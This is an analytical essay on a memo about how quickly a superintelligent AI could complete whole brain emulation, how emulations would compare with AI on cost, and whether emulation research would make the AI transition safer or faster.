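*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how quickly a superintelligent AI could finish developing whole brain emulation. Such an AI could trace neurons at almost no cost and design much better experiments, but people or robots would still have to grow cells and handle tissue. According to the memo, the work would take at least about six months, even if nearly everything works the first time and somebody spends around $10 billion on equipment, and more than a year is more likely.

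| Step | Estimated time | What is physical | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron measurements | 3–12 months | Each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature | Two to four batches are enough |
| Mouse validation | 2–4 months | Preparing and scanning a brain takes weeks | Few attempts fail |
| Human scan | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation takes several weeks | Tens of thousands of fast microscopes are ready |

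Each step needs results from the one before. The lowest estimates add up to seven months and the highest to 20, so some steps would have to overlap to finish in six months.

The neuron measurements are meant to show how synapses change as a brain learns. Technicians would grow neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for the cells to mature, unless it could speed up their growth.

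The number of batches is much less certain. The memo's best case is two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. Researchers worked out simple spike-timing rules for one type of synapse from about 100 recordings, but nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Labs could make the extra measurements in parallel, so the work needn't take longer. But if neurons in a dish learn differently from neurons in a brain, more measurements of the same kind won't help.

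An AI might replace most of these experiments with simulations that follow the molecules inside a synapse. With current algorithms, one simulated measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30–100 in the laboratory. The simulation would give a complete record instead of one snapshot, but the extra information probably wouldn't justify the price. A superintelligent AI could change that by inventing faster algorithms. According to the memo, at least one batch of real neurons would probably still be needed as a check.

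If scanning a human brain takes 16,000 microscope-years, scanning a mouse brain takes about seven, or less than a month with 100 microscopes. Finding out why an emulated mouse doesn't behave properly could take much longer. If the team had missed an important molecule, it would have to scan another mouse, and each new attempt could take weeks or months. Testing whether the emulation learns properly would be especially slow. A cautious team might also emulate a monkey before risking a human brain.

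The memo says chemical preparation alone takes several weeks for the human scan, however much equipment the team has. Its appendix gives only four to five days for a cubic-millimetre block to go from cutting to imaging. The extra time may be needed to chemically fix the whole brain, but the memo doesn't explain the difference.

After that, scanning speed depends on the number of microscopes. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, with parts costing $4–8 billion. It would need four times as many if the tissue needs four rounds of staining and imaging. Companies now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The memo assumes factories could build the new ones during the neuron experiments, which would mean raising production more than a hundredfold. Nobody has yet built a microscope with the required speed and resolution.

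A superintelligent AI might find a better way to scan. Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that emulation probably requires nanoscale neural probes, which could record a living brain in finer detail than a single cell. The memo expresses doubt that any method could get petabytes of data out of a living brain without damaging it, but says that little effort went into ruling out nanotechnology.

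The time needed for cells and chemistry therefore supports a minimum of several months. The estimate of about a year is less certain because it assumes that the microscopes arrive on time, that the neuron rules work in a whole brain, and that superintelligence is available from the start. An Automated Coder could write tracing software but might not help with a failed stain, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work.

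Even so, emulation could arrive much earlier. If superintelligence arrived in 2035 and the work took two years, the first human emulation would run in 2037, 27 years before the median in Sandberg's model.

### Competing with AI for work

An AI that could do decades of neuroscience in a year or two would already be a better researcher than almost anyone it might emulate. The emulation would also be expensive. The memo estimates that an hour of its thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000, depending on how fast it runs, compared with $200 for a senior professional. That cost would have to fall by a factor of 8 to 40 to meet the limit in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AI.

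Cheaper chips would help emulations compete with people, but not with AI, which runs on the same chips. More efficient emulation programs might narrow the gap with AI. Six halvings of the number of chips needed, a generous limit for a program that still stores every synapse, would reduce an emulation from 20,000 chips to about 310.

| What runs on 20,000 H100s | Chips for each | Number running at once |
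|---|---|---|
| Human emulations | 20,000 | 1 |
| Human emulations after six halvings | about 310 | 64 |
| Larger AI models that might exist by 2028–2030 | 100 | 200 |
| Frontier AI models, by the memo's estimate | 8–16 | 1,250–2,500 |

These figures count running copies and don't measure the quality of their work. The memo also compares the cost of writing 2,000 words, which is a few cents for an AI model and roughly a million times as much for an emulation that takes several hours. This comparison is fair only if the two pieces are equally good.

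Still, there are reasons to expect AI to keep its advantage. Evolution had to build brains that could grow from cells, run on little energy and control a body. Much of what a brain does is irrelevant to abstract thought, and AI developers can leave it out, but an emulation has to reproduce it. A distilled emulation would need less computing power, but according to the memo it would probably inherit many of the same inefficiencies.

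If this is right, the first emulations would add almost nothing to intelligence growth. One per cent of the chips forecast for the end of 2026 could run either 20 emulations or 25,000 to 50,000 copies of an AI model. If each emulation did research as good as each AI copy's, the 20 emulations would add less than 0.1 per cent to the total research. In Bostrom's terms, AI would already supply most of the optimisation power. Emulations might still be much easier to improve than to create, but few companies would have a reason to improve them.

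If AI cheaper than emulations arrived first, Hanson's emulation economy would never start. Wages would fall towards the cost of running the AI rather than an emulation, and no employer would pay for the 20,000 chips an emulation needs.

### If AI stalls or governments restrict it

Emulations would have a market if AI stopped improving before it could do everything people do. Suppose AI systems wrote excellent software but couldn't learn an unfamiliar job over several months. Companies might then pay a lot for an emulated engineer who could. But AI with that weakness would also be less useful for building emulations, so they would probably take decades to arrive.

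A ban on further AI development could leave a similar gap. The memo describes this as the best case for emulation, but the ban would have to be unusual. It would have to come after AI had become good enough to solve the neuroscience, and governments would still have to let people use that AI for emulation. An earlier ban would leave researchers without that help.

The ban would also have to last. If it has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and an emulation takes T months to build, then:

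chance that the ban lasts long enough = e^(−hT)

If the project takes 12 months and the ban lasts a year on average, the chance of finishing before the ban ends is 37 per cent. The memo estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AI arrives would save only about nine days, raising that chance by less than one percentage point. It also gives only a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle, and a 10 per cent chance that politics would then permit a ban. Together, these two guesses give the scenario a 1 per cent chance.

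### If people trust emulations more

Eth's case for emulation rests on safety. He compares three routes to AI with human-level general intelligence.

| Route | What builders need | Eth's view of its safety |
|---|---|---|
| AI designed from scratch | AI research and computing power | Difficult to give human values |
| AI based loosely on the brain | General principles of how the brain works | Least safe, because it is messy and lacks built-in human values |
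| Emulation of a particular person | Detailed knowledge of the brain and more computing power | Safest to build first, if it keeps that person's values |

In a graph, Eth shows expected safety falling as AI becomes more like a brain, then rising steeply near a full emulation. He agrees with Bostrom that AI designed from scratch would eventually be more powerful, so a second transition would follow emulation. He thinks carefully chosen emulations could make that transition safer, because they could study the problem much faster than living people.

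This argument is much weaker if powerful AI already exists. It also draws on Hanson's estimate that emulations might think about 1,000 times as fast as people, whereas the memo's limit on current hardware is about five times.

Emulations may not deserve that much trust either. *Superintelligence 27*, another part of the online guide to *Superintelligence*, summarises the book's warning that an emulation could be accurate enough to earn money but not to preserve human values. The memo adds that slightly wrong learning rules could leave an emulation effectively drunk or insane. Developers can also inspect and test an AI system far more thoroughly than they have ever tested a person.

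Some people might still insist on a human mind for certain jobs, such as supervising powerful AI. Living people with AI tools could do most of those jobs at much lower cost. A few trusted emulations might make growth safer without speeding it up much.

### If emulation gets AI's budget

Brain emulation could arrive before advanced AI if it were funded on the same scale, but only if that spending started early. The memo puts AI research and development at $100–200 billion a year, and spending on brain emulation in the low tens of millions. One year of AI spending would probably cover the tens of billions of dollars that Schons expects a human emulation to cost.

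But such a small field couldn't use that much money quickly. According to the memo's forecast, even $1 billion would have essentially no useful effect if advanced AI is less than five years away. A huge budget would therefore matter mainly if advanced AI takes longer to arrive, leaving time to train people and repeat failed experiments.

### Would partial success speed up AI instead?

A project to emulate a brain might help create brain-inspired AI before any emulation worked. Bostrom worries about this because both need knowledge of how neurons compute. Brain-inspired AI can use a few general principles, while an emulation needs nearly every important detail, so the AI could easily come first. Eth hopes to avoid this by promoting nanoscale probes, which he thinks would favour emulation, but the same probes could also reveal the general principles.

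*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, argues that researchers can't reach a full emulation without first making partial ones, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron. If these partial emulations do very little, the project is still far from success, but if they are powerful, AI companies will copy the useful parts. Filling gaps in a brain model with machine learning could make matters worse by producing a capable system that is less like a person.

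A commenter on the LessWrong version agrees that a project close to a full human emulation would be dangerous, but defends mapping whole brains. He thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so a map of the whole brain would reveal little about that method beyond what small samples could show. The map would be more useful for studying innate drives such as compassion, which he attributes to a few thousand specialised groups of neurons. Researchers now carefully describe only about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate covering them all would take centuries.

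The memo estimates that a $100 million investment in emulation would speed up AI by only about a day:

time saved in years = neuroscience's share of AI progress × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or 0.8 days

The 3 per cent share is based partly on a list of major AI advances. Neuroscience strongly influenced some early advances, including the first neural networks, but had no meaningful role in most later ones, such as the transformer design behind today's language models. The memo's full range is 0.2 to 4 days.

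An average gain of one day could include a small chance of a much larger one. The memo also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings AI forward by five years. If emulation research contributes in proportion to its budget, spending $100 million on it gives roughly a 1 in 750 chance of supplying that idea. The average gain is still only two or three days.

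The post's author accepts that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI so far, but argues that this is because neuroscientists haven't made much progress. That is compatible with the memo's position. The memo is probably right about the next $100 million, but its method is little help in judging a project that is close to working. Even if the effect grew only in proportion to spending, a $30 billion project would bring AI forward by about eight months. A nearly complete emulation could contribute far more than its share of the budget would suggest, because it would contain a working model of how people learn.

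This matters more if AI would otherwise arrive late. If an Automated Coder appears in 2028, emulation researchers will have very little time to discover anything that AI companies could use. If AI takes until 2050, researchers might emulate a mouse before then, and companies could study a mammal's learning rules years before anyone could emulate a human.
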